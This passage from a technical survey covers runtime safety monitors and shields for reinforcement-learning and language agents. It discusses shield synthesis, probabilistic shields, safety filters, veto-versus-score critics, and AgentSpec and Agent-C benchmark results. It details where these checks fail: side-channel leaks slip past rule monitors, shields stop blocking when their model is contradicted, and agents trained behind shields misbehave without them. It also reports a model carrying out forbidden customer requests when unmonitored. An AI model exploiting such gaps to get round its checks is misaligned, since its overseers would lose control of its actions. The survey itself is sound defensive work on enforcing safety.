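Even this rule depends on its definition of "send". Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition has to include them all. The proof covers only the steps that the automaton recognizes as sending, and a message may get out through other steps.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Schneider had thought it made no material difference whether a monitor stopped a program or substituted an acceptable step. Ligatti et al. require the monitor to be sound, so that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it doesn't change the meaning of an execution that already obeys.

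Under one such policy, a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds back each action but reports to the program that it succeeded. When the program writes the record, the monitor releases the held actions. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect, and the policy is satisfied because the program has done nothing. Databases use a similar method to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

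The method works when a long execution keeps reaching points where everything so far obeys the policy, because the monitor can release the held actions at each of those points. Ligatti and colleagues call policies that meet this condition renewal properties. They include every safety property and some, but not all, policies about eventual completion. For example, they exclude the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could obey this rule while always opening the next resource before closing the previous one, so there would never be a point when all of them were closed and the monitor could release the held actions.

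A monitor also can't delay some actions while the program continues. If it holds back an email, for example, no reply will come for the program to react to. This suggests that a coding agent's file changes can stay in a private copy until a check at the end, but a message to a customer needs a decision before it goes out.

### How to compute a shield

A monitor that stops the system only when it is about to violate a rule can act too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to start braking long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues compute shields that keep the system out of any state from which a violation may be unavoidable.

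A hot-water tank that holds 100 liters illustrates the method. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but starts without a model of how energy use depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. People draw between 0 and 1 liter per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

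Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", where each step is one second.

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) keep the water between the limits.
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) means that whenever a closed valve opens, it stays open for two further steps. A matching formula covers closing.

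The construction then has five stages:

1. **Specification automaton.** A program translates the formulas into an automaton. Its states record what the rules depend on, such as how long the valve has had its present setting. Any step that breaks a rule leads to an error state.
2. **Abstraction.** A second automaton describes how the water level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 liters per second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction must include everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out energy use, which has no bearing on the rules.
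3. **Product game.** The developers combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. At each turn the environment chooses any water level that the abstraction permits, and the system chooses a valve setting. The system loses if the game reaches an error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. **Winning region.** This is the set *W* of states from which the system can avoid errors forever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm starts with all the states that are not errors. It removes each state in which some move by the environment leaves the system without a safe reply, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
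5. **Allowed actions.** In game state *g*, after observing the water level *l*, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead back into *W*. In symbols, it allows {*a* : *δ*(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}, where *δ* gives the next state.

Suppose the tank contains 95 liters and the valve has been closed for a while. Opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment. But if the inflow is 2 liters per second and nobody draws water, the level reaches 97 liters after one second and 99 after two. The valve must then either stay open and cause an overflow or close too early, and both break a rule. The state that follows the opening is therefore outside the winning region, so the shield blocks the valve from opening.

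Three seconds of inflow at 2 liters per second adds 6 liters, and the level has to stay below 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 liters can leave the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, allowing the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. A vaguer abstraction allows more such environments, so the shield blocks more actions. If the developers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 liters per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 84 liters, even if the real inflow never exceeded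 2 liters per second.

Computing a shield took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a simple driving simulation. In the simulation, the shielded learner never crashed, while a learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. Across four test domains, the shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the learner a list of safe actions, and post-posed if it replaces the learner's unsafe choices. The learner can also give a post-posed shield a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

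If a shield replaces an action while the agent is still learning, the agent can credit the reward to the wrong action. Say the tank is at 95 liters, the learner chooses "open", and the shield keeps the valve closed. Energy use stays low, so the learner gets a good reward. If it credits this reward to "open", it has no reason to stop choosing "open" at 95 liters, and the choice may become part of its best policy. This is harmless while the shield corrects the choice, but without the shield the tank could overflow.

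Developers can instead penalize each choice that the shield corrects. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this still doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe choices. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake must not crash into itself or its opponent. Their shields blocked dangerous turns before the agent could choose them, and some also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked turn. One agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which is a risky way to win. After training, each version of this agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

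| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four versions played about equally well. Without it, the version that had trained unshielded had 43 fewer wins, and the others had between 143 and 208 fewer. Penalties reduced these losses, but not to the level of the version trained unshielded. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble learning from the penalties because they punished turns that might lead to a crash later, rather than the crash itself. In a second experiment, with an agent that mostly avoided its opponent, strict penalties reduced crashes much more. The size of the effect depends on the task, but an agent that trains behind a shield can be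 more dangerous without it than one that never had a shield.

### Where the proof stops

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment does only what the abstraction permits and the system starts in the winning region, then every execution satisfies the specification forever, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so the guarantee holds even if the learner chooses actions at random or adversarially.

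The shield's guarantee depends heavily on assumptions about the environment. If higher pressure in the pipe raised the inflow to 3 liters per second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 liters, and three seconds of inflow would bring the total to 102. The proof would still be correct, but it covers only a tank with an inflow of at most 2 liters per second.

The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. When an observation contradicts the abstraction, the product game therefore moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win for the system. Every action from that state is a winning one, so the shield as they construct it stops blocking anything. In the example, this happens after one second, when the level has jumped by 3 liters. The jump shows that the model is wrong, so a developer could use it to trigger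 an alarm or an emergency procedure. A level sensor that is stuck at 80 liters may give no such warning.

A developer can also update the model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive shields, which Pranger and colleagues proposed. With these, the system re-estimates the environment's behavior during operation and periodically computes a new shield from the improved model. Each new shield can protect only later steps.

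For a language agent, the abstraction would have to cover the possible effects of tool calls on files, accounts and other people's systems. These effects are much harder to write down than the flow of water through a valve.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. On a road with other drivers, this might rule out every action, including staying parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. Their model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible result of each action. For every action *a*, a program calculates *r*(*a*), the probability of a violation if the agent takes *a* and then behaves as safely as possible. With *r*\* for the lowest such risk among the available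 actions, the shield allows *a* if

*δ* × *r*(*a*) ≤ *r*\*

The developers choose *δ* between 0 and 1. At 0.1, the shield allows actions up to ten times as risky as the safest one. At 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. Because the shield compares each action with the safest one available, at least one action always passes, even when every action is dangerous.

However, the rule does not limit the total risk. If an agent faces 20 decisions in a row, each with a cautious option that has a 0.1% chance of disaster and a hasty one with a 1% chance, a shield with *δ* = 0.1 allows the hasty option every time. An agent that always takes it has a total risk of 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, compared with 2% for an agent that is always cautious. The rule allows this because each calculation of *r*(*a*) assumes that the agent will take the cautious option in every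 later decision.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield solves this problem perfectly. Its example amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always ends in disaster, and the specification limits the probability of disaster to 50%. An agent that would take the dangerous action only in the left room meets this limit exactly, as does one that would take it only in the right room. An agent that would take it in either room is certain to end in disaster.

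The shield observes only the room that the agent actually enters. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it lets the last of these agents through. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the specification. A shield therefore can't both guarantee the limit and let every acceptable agent act without interference.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the best about paths the agent didn't take. It adds up the risk along the actual path and, once the total exceeds the limit, allows only the safest actions. It blocks little but doesn't fully guarantee that risk stays within the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths and does guarantee this, but in their experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield. A saturated shield follows rules fixed in advance, such as allowing a dangerous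 action in one room but not another, and could not allow anything more without breaking the limit. No known algorithm computes such a shield directly, so Heck and colleagues approximate one step by step from logs or the agent's ongoing experience. These approximations keep the guarantee at every stage and were much less restrictive than the pessimistic shields, although they can need many recorded situations.

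These calculations require known probabilities, which developers rarely have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns a range for each probability from samples and calculates the risk using the worst values in those ranges. The resulting shield keeps the agent within the safety limit with high confidence, and the agent's performance improves with more samples. The paper also proves that the shield admits every policy that is safe under these worst-case values. The two-room example implies that a shield can admit all of these policies only if it has some information about what the policy would do on paths the agent didn't take.

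Computing time is another obstacle, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of details in the model. Könighofer and colleagues report that an earlier shield for a game similar to theirs, which looked 10 steps ahead, took about six hours to compute. Their method computes the risks during the game, only for the next decision, and could look up to 17 steps ahead in less than a second. But a shield with a limited horizon may let the agent enter a situation where every action is dangerous, because the danger was one step beyond the horizon.

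*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that makes these shields easier to use. A developer supplies a model and a safety property, and the tool calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides the risky ones from the learner. In a test on slippery ground next to lava, shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% made the agent keep its distance from the lava. A few violations remained, as expected with thresholds above zero, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training.

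### Simplex and safety filters

In the Simplex design, an advanced controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the system, and a second controller that is simple enough to verify serves as a backup. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to keep the system safe. Before each action, a switch predicts the next state and lets the action go ahead if that state is in *R*. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The system therefore always stays in *R*, and the developers have to verify only the simple controller, the switch and the prediction.

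Simplex usually interferes more than a shield does. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield lets the agent choose any safe action, while Simplex imposes its simple controller's action. Simplex may also intervene earlier. If a car's simple controller can only brake, Simplex has to take over while braking can still prevent a collision, even if the learned driver could safely steer around the obstacle a moment later.

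Model predictive shielding avoids computing *R* in advance. Before each action, it checks whether the trusted controller could bring the system from the resulting state to a permanently safe one, such as standing still, within a fixed number of steps. If not, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

Control theorists have developed safety filters for systems with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. The basic concept is a controlled invariant set, a set of states from each of which some input keeps the system inside the set. It corresponds to the winning region of a shield. One way to describe such a set is with a barrier function *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter takes the proposer's input *u*<sub>des</sub> and returns the closest input *u*<sub>act</sub> that satisfies

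d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

where *α* is a positive constant. The condition lets the system approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. For a robot that drives toward a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. With *α* = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 meters per second when *h* is 10 meters, and at up to 1 meter per second when *h* is 2 meters. The filter passes a command to drive at 3 meters per second unchanged in the first position and reduces it to 1 in the second.

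The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy vehicle needs room to brake, so its barrier function has to include speed as well as distance. A filter's reliability depends on how accurate its equations of motion are, just as a shield's depends on its abstraction.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns the safe set from data, for environments of a restricted mathematical form. The method starts with a small set already known to be safe. It uses one batch of data to propose a larger set and a separate batch to test it, because testing the set on the same data used to propose it would make it look safer than it is. The filter adopts the larger set only if it passes; otherwise it keeps the old one. Any learning program can run behind the filter.

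### Enforcing progress

A shield has more information than the monitors in Schneider's result, because its model also describes what could happen next. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to enforce eventual completion as well as safety. For instance, a delivery robot might have to keep returning to its charging station. The shield needs a map of which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is.

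The shield works with learned policies that assign a probability to each action. It removes unsafe actions and raises the probability of those that lead toward the required goal. A setting *γ* determines how strongly it does this, and the user can change *γ* while the robot is running. When *γ* is low, the robot mostly follows its learned policy and visits the station occasionally. Raising *γ* makes it visit more often. If a motor fails or the user adds a new goal, the shield can adapt without retraining the policy.

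Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy meets its requirements and that, under a condition on the map, a low enough *γ* keeps its average reward arbitrarily close to the unshielded policy's. The guarantee covers the long run and sets no deadline, so a robot whose battery will be empty in ten minutes also needs a safety rule that requires it to reach the charging station in time.

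## What changes when a critic vetoes instead of scoring?

SayCan's scores and a shield's vetoes often lead to the same action. The difference matters most when the proposer strongly prefers a wrong action, because that preference can outweigh a low score from the critic but can't override a veto.

### A constructed case

Someone asks a kitchen robot to heat lunch, and the robot can put either a metal bowl or a ceramic bowl in the microwave. Metal can spark in a microwave and start a fire. The system multiplies the scores for each bowl and chooses the bowl with the higher product. The numbers in this example are invented.

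| Situation | Bowl | Proposer's probability | Affordance score | Safety score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety score | Metal | 0.60 | 0.90 | none | 0.54 |
| | Ceramic | 0.30 | 0.80 | none | 0.24 |
| Safety score added | Metal | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.162 |
| | Ceramic | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| More confident proposer | Metal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| | Ceramic | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

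Without a safety score, the metal bowl ranks first, even if its affordance score is perfectly accurate. Adding a safety score moves the ceramic bowl into first place. But when the proposer becomes more confident, the metal bowl ranks first again, although the bowls and the microwave haven't changed.

### When confidence outweighs the critics

Write *p* for the proposer's probability, *a* for the affordance score and *c* for the safety score, with *u* for the unsafe action and *s* for the safe one. The unsafe action wins when *p*<sub>u</sub> × *a*<sub>u</sub> × *c*<sub>u</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>s</sub> × *a*<sub>s</sub> × *c*<sub>s</sub>. If all the numbers are positive, this is the same as

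*p*<sub>u</sub> / *p*<sub>s</sub> > (*a*<sub>s</sub> × *c*<sub>s</sub>) / (*a*<sub>u</sub> × *c*<sub>u</sub>)

The left side is the proposer's confidence ratio, and the right side is the critics' opposing ratio. For the two bowls, the opposing ratio is 0.80 / 0.27, or about 3. The confidence ratio was 2 at first, which was too low, and then rose to 18.

Lowering the safety score raises the confidence ratio the proposer needs to outweigh it, but the proposer can still reach that ratio. If the metal bowl has a safety score of 0.001, the proposer needs a ratio of about 889, which it exceeds by giving the metal bowl a probability of 0.999 and the other bowl 0.001. When the scores are multiplied, only a safety score of zero rules out the metal bowl at every confidence ratio, so only zero is a veto. SayCan has vetoes of this kind for picking up objects, because its developers set low values to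 exactly zero, but they concern feasibility, not safety.

Grounded Decoding, the system that scores a robot's commands word by word, comes very close to a safety veto. In one test, Huang and colleagues had a simulated robot pack boxes and treated knives and red boxes as hazards. A rule gave a tiny positive score to any command that mentioned a hazard, so that the combined probability could not fall to zero. A confident enough proposer could therefore still outweigh the rule, although they describe it as strict enforcement. Scores for feasibility, safety and user preferences together raised the success rate on packing tasks from 11% to 79%.

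A developer could also give the safety score more weight by raising it to a power. Cubing it lowers the metal bowl's score from 0.3 to 0.027 and raises the safety ratio favoring the ceramic bowl from 3 to about 33. The ceramic bowl then wins if the confidence ratio favoring the metal bowl is 18, but loses if it is 50.

Another option is to limit the confidence ratio. *ConceptBot* (2025), a robot planner that also multiplies the two kinds of score, asks a language model for five answers and counts how often each action appears. If two actions both appear, the ratio of their counts is at most 4 to 1. In the microwave case, the metal bowl would then lose with any safety score below about 0.22. But if all five answers are the metal bowl, the ceramic bowl gets zero, and the metal bowl wins with any positive safety score.

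The need for a score of exactly zero comes from multiplication. A product of probabilities can't fall below zero, so a fire counts as no worse than doing nothing. Suppose the system instead subtracts the expected harm and gives each action the value

*p* × *a* − *L* × *a* × (1 − *c*)

where *L* is how bad a fire is compared with how good a hot lunch is. Because *p* can't exceed 1, the value is negative at every level of confidence if *L* is greater than 1 / (1 − *c*). For the metal bowl, that is about 1.43. If the robot can also wait, with a value of zero, it will never choose the metal bowl. A large enough penalty therefore acts as a veto on every action whose safety score is below 1 − 1/*L*.

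A penalty can take the place of a veto when the system calculates the penalty before it acts. A learner that discovers penalties by trial and error has to take unsafe actions first. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielding, which blocks unsafe actions, on a simulated robot that had to visit colored squares in order without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. An unshielded learner with large penalties never reached the highest reward, while a shielded one did.

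### The same lunch with a shield

If the specification is "never put metal in the microwave", the shield removes the metal bowl from the list of actions, so the robot uses the ceramic one. This happens whether the proposer gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.60 or 0.999. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* hides such actions from the learner, which has the same effect as multiplying their probability by zero.

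A shield can also account for later steps. Metal in a microwave is dangerous when the microwave is running, so a more exact specification would forbid only that combination. If only the robot can press start, the shield lets it put the metal bowl in, then blocks it from pressing start until it takes the bowl out. If the abstraction includes the possibility that a person might press start at any moment, the shield blocks the robot from putting the bowl in.

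SayCan would score "press start" as a new decision after the bowl was inside the microwave. The language model might then give it an even higher probability, because starting the microwave is the obvious next step.

### What the veto costs

To use a veto, somebody has to supply an exact rule or a threshold. "No metal" is easy to state, but it would also forbid a metal rack that the manufacturer made for the microwave. With a threshold of 0.5 on the safety score, the system rejects a score of 0.49 and treats 0.51 and 1.0 as equally acceptable. If a bowl with a metal rim scores 0.51, it passes, and the system could then choose it over the ceramic bowl because the proposer prefers it. Heck and colleagues describe the threshold in one common kind of probabilistic shield as hard to tune.

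A veto blocks an action even when the critic is wrong. If a camera mistakes a shiny ceramic bowl for metal, the robot refuses to use the bowl, even when the proposer has good reason to be 99.9% confident in its proposal. If the system instead multiplied the proposer's and critic's scores, the proposer's confidence could outweigh the camera's mistake. But multiplying would also let a wrong proposer outweigh a correct critic, unless something else in the system can tell the two situations apart.

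*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing decisions waste information. A sensor may report a 60% chance of fire ahead, but a hard veto has to round this to "fire" or "no fire". The paper's method instead multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper calls this a shield, but it is a score in the sense used here. It proves that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state, according to the safety model.

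Even with that guarantee, the risk can remain high. If the two bowls are the only options and the robot picks between them at random according to the proposer's probabilities, it chooses the metal bowl 67% of the time. Multiplying those probabilities by the safety scores reduces this to 38%. With the more confident proposer, the same step only reduces it from 95% to 84%.

In three simple games, Yang and colleagues compared their method with a hard veto that used the same safety sensors. Their learners broke the safety rules 24.5% less often with noisy sensors and 25.7% less often with perfect ones, so rounding noisy readings can't be the main explanation. Their method also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, including ones it never takes, and this may account for much of the difference.

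The hard veto failed most clearly in a racing game where the car had to stay off the grass. The sensors located the grass but didn't measure the car's inertia. Even with perfect readings, the learner with the hard veto drove onto the grass 18% more often than a learner with no protection. Yang and colleagues' method reduced violations by about 50% compared with the unprotected learner. The hard veto's result is evidence against vetoes based on too little information, but Yang and colleagues did not test shields that need a full model of the environment, which could have included the car's speed.

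*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) offers a compromise by changing a robot model's action probabilities as little as possible while ensuring a chosen level of compliance with a rule written in temporal logic. If a similar system required an average safety score of at least 0.95 for the two bowls, it could choose the metal bowl at most about 7% of the time, however confident the proposer was, but the robot would still sometimes put metal in the microwave.

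### The two designs compared

The table compares SayCan's affordance scores with a classical shield.

| | Affordance scoring | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | Whether a skill is likely to succeed | Whether an action could lead to a violation |
| Source of knowledge | Recorded attempts, plus hand-written rules for some skills | A specification and an abstraction |
| One step or many | The next skill | All later steps that the abstraction permits |
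| When the model of the world is wrong | The ranking may be wrong, and the robot may not notice that a skill has failed | The guarantee no longer applies, and the shield may allow a violation |
| What is guaranteed | Nothing about safety | No violations, if the abstraction is correct and the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe |
| When every option is refused | Positive scores refuse nothing, so the best of the poor options wins; SayCan can also choose "done" | This cannot happen under the conditions of the guarantee |

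A critic that scores can also look further ahead. Yang and colleagues extended their safety score from one step to three in a game with moving ghosts, and violations fell by about 30%. But each evaluation took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01, and with four steps it took 27 seconds.

Shields that accept some risk need a rule for when no action is safe enough. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action that meets a required probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action meets it, the shield allows every action whose probability is within a fixed margin of the highest. Jansen and colleagues instead always compare actions with the safest one.

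Suppose the robot has only two metal bowls, with safety probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. With a margin of 0.10, the second rule allows both. This fallback makes sense for a moving car, which has to do something. The kitchen robot can wait, so its developers should include waiting in the list of actions. Waiting then meets the safety requirement, and the shield blocks both bowls.

### Veto first, then score

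A system can veto unsafe options and then score the rest for feasibility. In the microwave case, the shield removes the metal bowl, and the robot ranks the remaining options by the proposer's probability times the affordance score. A high proposer probability can still outweigh a low affordance score, but this usually wastes only time.

The products from SayCan could rank the actions, and a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues could then carry out the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action that isn't on it, which may be useless for the task. A longer list helps because it is more likely to include a safe action. In one of the simulated worlds Alshiekh and colleagues used, only a learner that ranked three actions at a time found the best path, while learners that proposed a single action found a worse one.

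Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, tested a general version of this combination. A model produces several candidates, such as programs or robot plans. The system removes any candidate that fails a hard check, ranks the rest by a combined score, and abstains if none is left. Ramesh and Huang reserve the veto for requirements a candidate must meet whatever its other merits, and for checks that rarely pass a bad candidate. Their combined score leaves out the proposer's confidence, so a high confidence ratio can't outweigh the other scores.

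Four models each wrote eight programs for each of 25 programming tasks. The hard checks tested whether a program could be parsed, imported and run once. Compared with taking the first program, the method improved the combined result for correctness and security with all four models, by 0.013 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user would probably see smaller gains, because the scores included results from the benchmark's own tests.

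Abstaining also affects the results. With one model, Qwen3-Coder, the security score rose from 0.66 to 0.94, but the system abstained on four of the 25 tasks, and Ramesh and Huang count an abstention as fully secure. The combined result, which counts an abstention as zero, rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

In the most elaborate part of the system, a language model chose weights for the scores on each task, but this did not work measurably better than equal weights. Ramesh and Huang found that the candidates that passed the hard checks had very similar scores. In terms of the confidence-ratio condition, the critics' opposing ratio was close to 1, and giving more weight to such a ratio barely changes it. Choosing the program in which the model was most confident did worse than choosing at random among those that passed the hard checks. On questions about retrieved documents, however, confidence was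 the best guide for two of the four models.

Their robot tests used a different mix of vetoes and scores. The hard checks covered the plan's format, whether its objects existed and whether the arm could reach them. The distance to fragile objects was only a score. With the main model, the method produced a successful and safe plan in 13 of 15 scenes, compared with 12 for the model's first plan. In the other two scenes, none of the 12 candidate plans was safe, and the system chose one anyway. A veto on the distance could have made it abstain. A developer can use distance for both, vetoing plans below a minimum and giving the rest higher scores for larger distances.

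## How well do formal monitors work on language agents?

To put a veto on a language agent, a developer needs a language for writing the rule and a point in the agent's loop where a program can check it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, supply both. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take. When it occurs, the monitor tests the condition, and if the condition is true, it carries out the enforcement. One rule for a household robot reads:

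```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The language model plans to find a mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The monitor doesn't intervene until the robot is about to pour. It then runs `is_into_wettable_object`, a short function with a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the monitor ends the task. This one rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous household tasks in the experiments.

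Stopping is the harshest of the monitor's four possible responses. The monitor can also ask the user for approval, tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan another action, or run an action that the developer chose in advance. Wang and colleagues built the monitor into LangChain, a widely used library for language agents. The monitor can check rules before an action, after the result arrives, and when the agent declares the task finished. Testing a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

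### AgentSpec's results

Wang and colleagues define exactly what each rule does, but they don't prove that an agent under a set of rules will stay safe. Their evidence comes from tests in three domains, with rules they wrote or adopted from earlier work.

| Domain | Test | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds | The agent tried to run 422 programs | The monitor flagged 333 of them |
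| Household, dangerous tasks | Ten kinds of hazard | 0% to 79% carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% carried out |
| Household, safe tasks | Harmless counterparts | 59% completed | 54% completed |
| Driving | Eight scenarios in which the car had broken a rule or got stuck | Failure in each scenario | 100% compliance |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught more than 90% in the coding test, but the result works out at 79%. The difference seems to come from two kinds of flaw that the agent's programs did not actually contain. Without the programs in those two categories, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of its remaining misses involved side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. It flagged only 3 of the 25 side-channel programs.

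Under the coding rules, each flagged program went to a user for inspection. Wang and colleagues acted as the user and approved 58 of the 333 as harmless. Every instruction in this test was meant to be risky, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary programming. The household test includes safe tasks, and the rules lowered performance on them by about four percentage points.

The coding rules were written from descriptions of the same 25 risks that the test contains. The results therefore show that short rules can catch dangers somebody has already described, but not how many others the rules would miss. The driving result is also weak evidence about language agents, because the car ran on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model.

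### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. For the coding and household agents, they gave it three sample rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For driving, o1 had no example cases, and its rules prevented the failure in five of the eight scenarios.

The household result is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe the same figure in two ways. They report a precision (the share of blocked actions that were dangerous) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of dangerous actions that were blocked) of 70.96%. Elsewhere they give 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases the rules blocked, which is recall. The rules therefore missed either about 29% or about 4% of dangerous actions, depending on which description is right.

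Some of o1's rules were too narrow, such as one for protecting configuration files that recognized only the files mentioned in its examples. Others were too broad. o1 turned the instruction not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. Current models are much better programmers than o1, but the instruction doesn't specify which results are unsafe, and better programming can't supply that information.

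### Agent-C checks the order of actions

Many rules concern the order in which things happen. An online shop, for example, may require its customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules while the model is still generating a tool call. A developer writes the rule with words such as "Before" and "After", and Agent-C translates it into first-order logic. Slightly simplified, the shop's rule becomes

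∀*t* [ open(*t*, *o*) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t* : lookup(*t′*, *u*) ∧ owner(*o*) = *u* ]

In words, if the agent opens order *o* at step *t*, then at some earlier step *t′* it must have looked up a user *u* who owns that order. Agent-C enforces the rule as follows:

1. The model generates a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rule needs, such as the order's owner, from the shop's database.
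3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and turns the record and the rules into one formula.
4. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules.
5. If one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and the model generates another.

Agent-C can rewind the text to just before the tool's name when the model's weights are public, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt. On the shop tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rewinding cut output text by 40% and raised the share of completed tasks from 37% to 42%.

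Agent-C comes with a proof that, if the record satisfies the rules so far, it will still satisfy them after any call Agent-C releases, whatever the model proposes. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C discards the call, so a difficult formula can make it block a call that follows the rules but not release one that breaks them.

The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call. The guarantee is also weaker for rules about the future, as Schneider's limits on monitors would suggest. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C can't make the model close one. It can only end the session with an error. The solver's test is also less strict than a shield's. It requires only that some continuation obeys the rules, while a shield requires the agent to have a safe reply to everything the environment might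 do.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a second language model plays the customer. The last two columns count only the tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Proposer | Tasks | Rules obeyed, no monitor | Rules obeyed, Agent-C | Completed, no monitor | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
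| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

Completion rose in every row, probably because a model got another chance to do the task properly after a refused call. The weakest proposer gained the most. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

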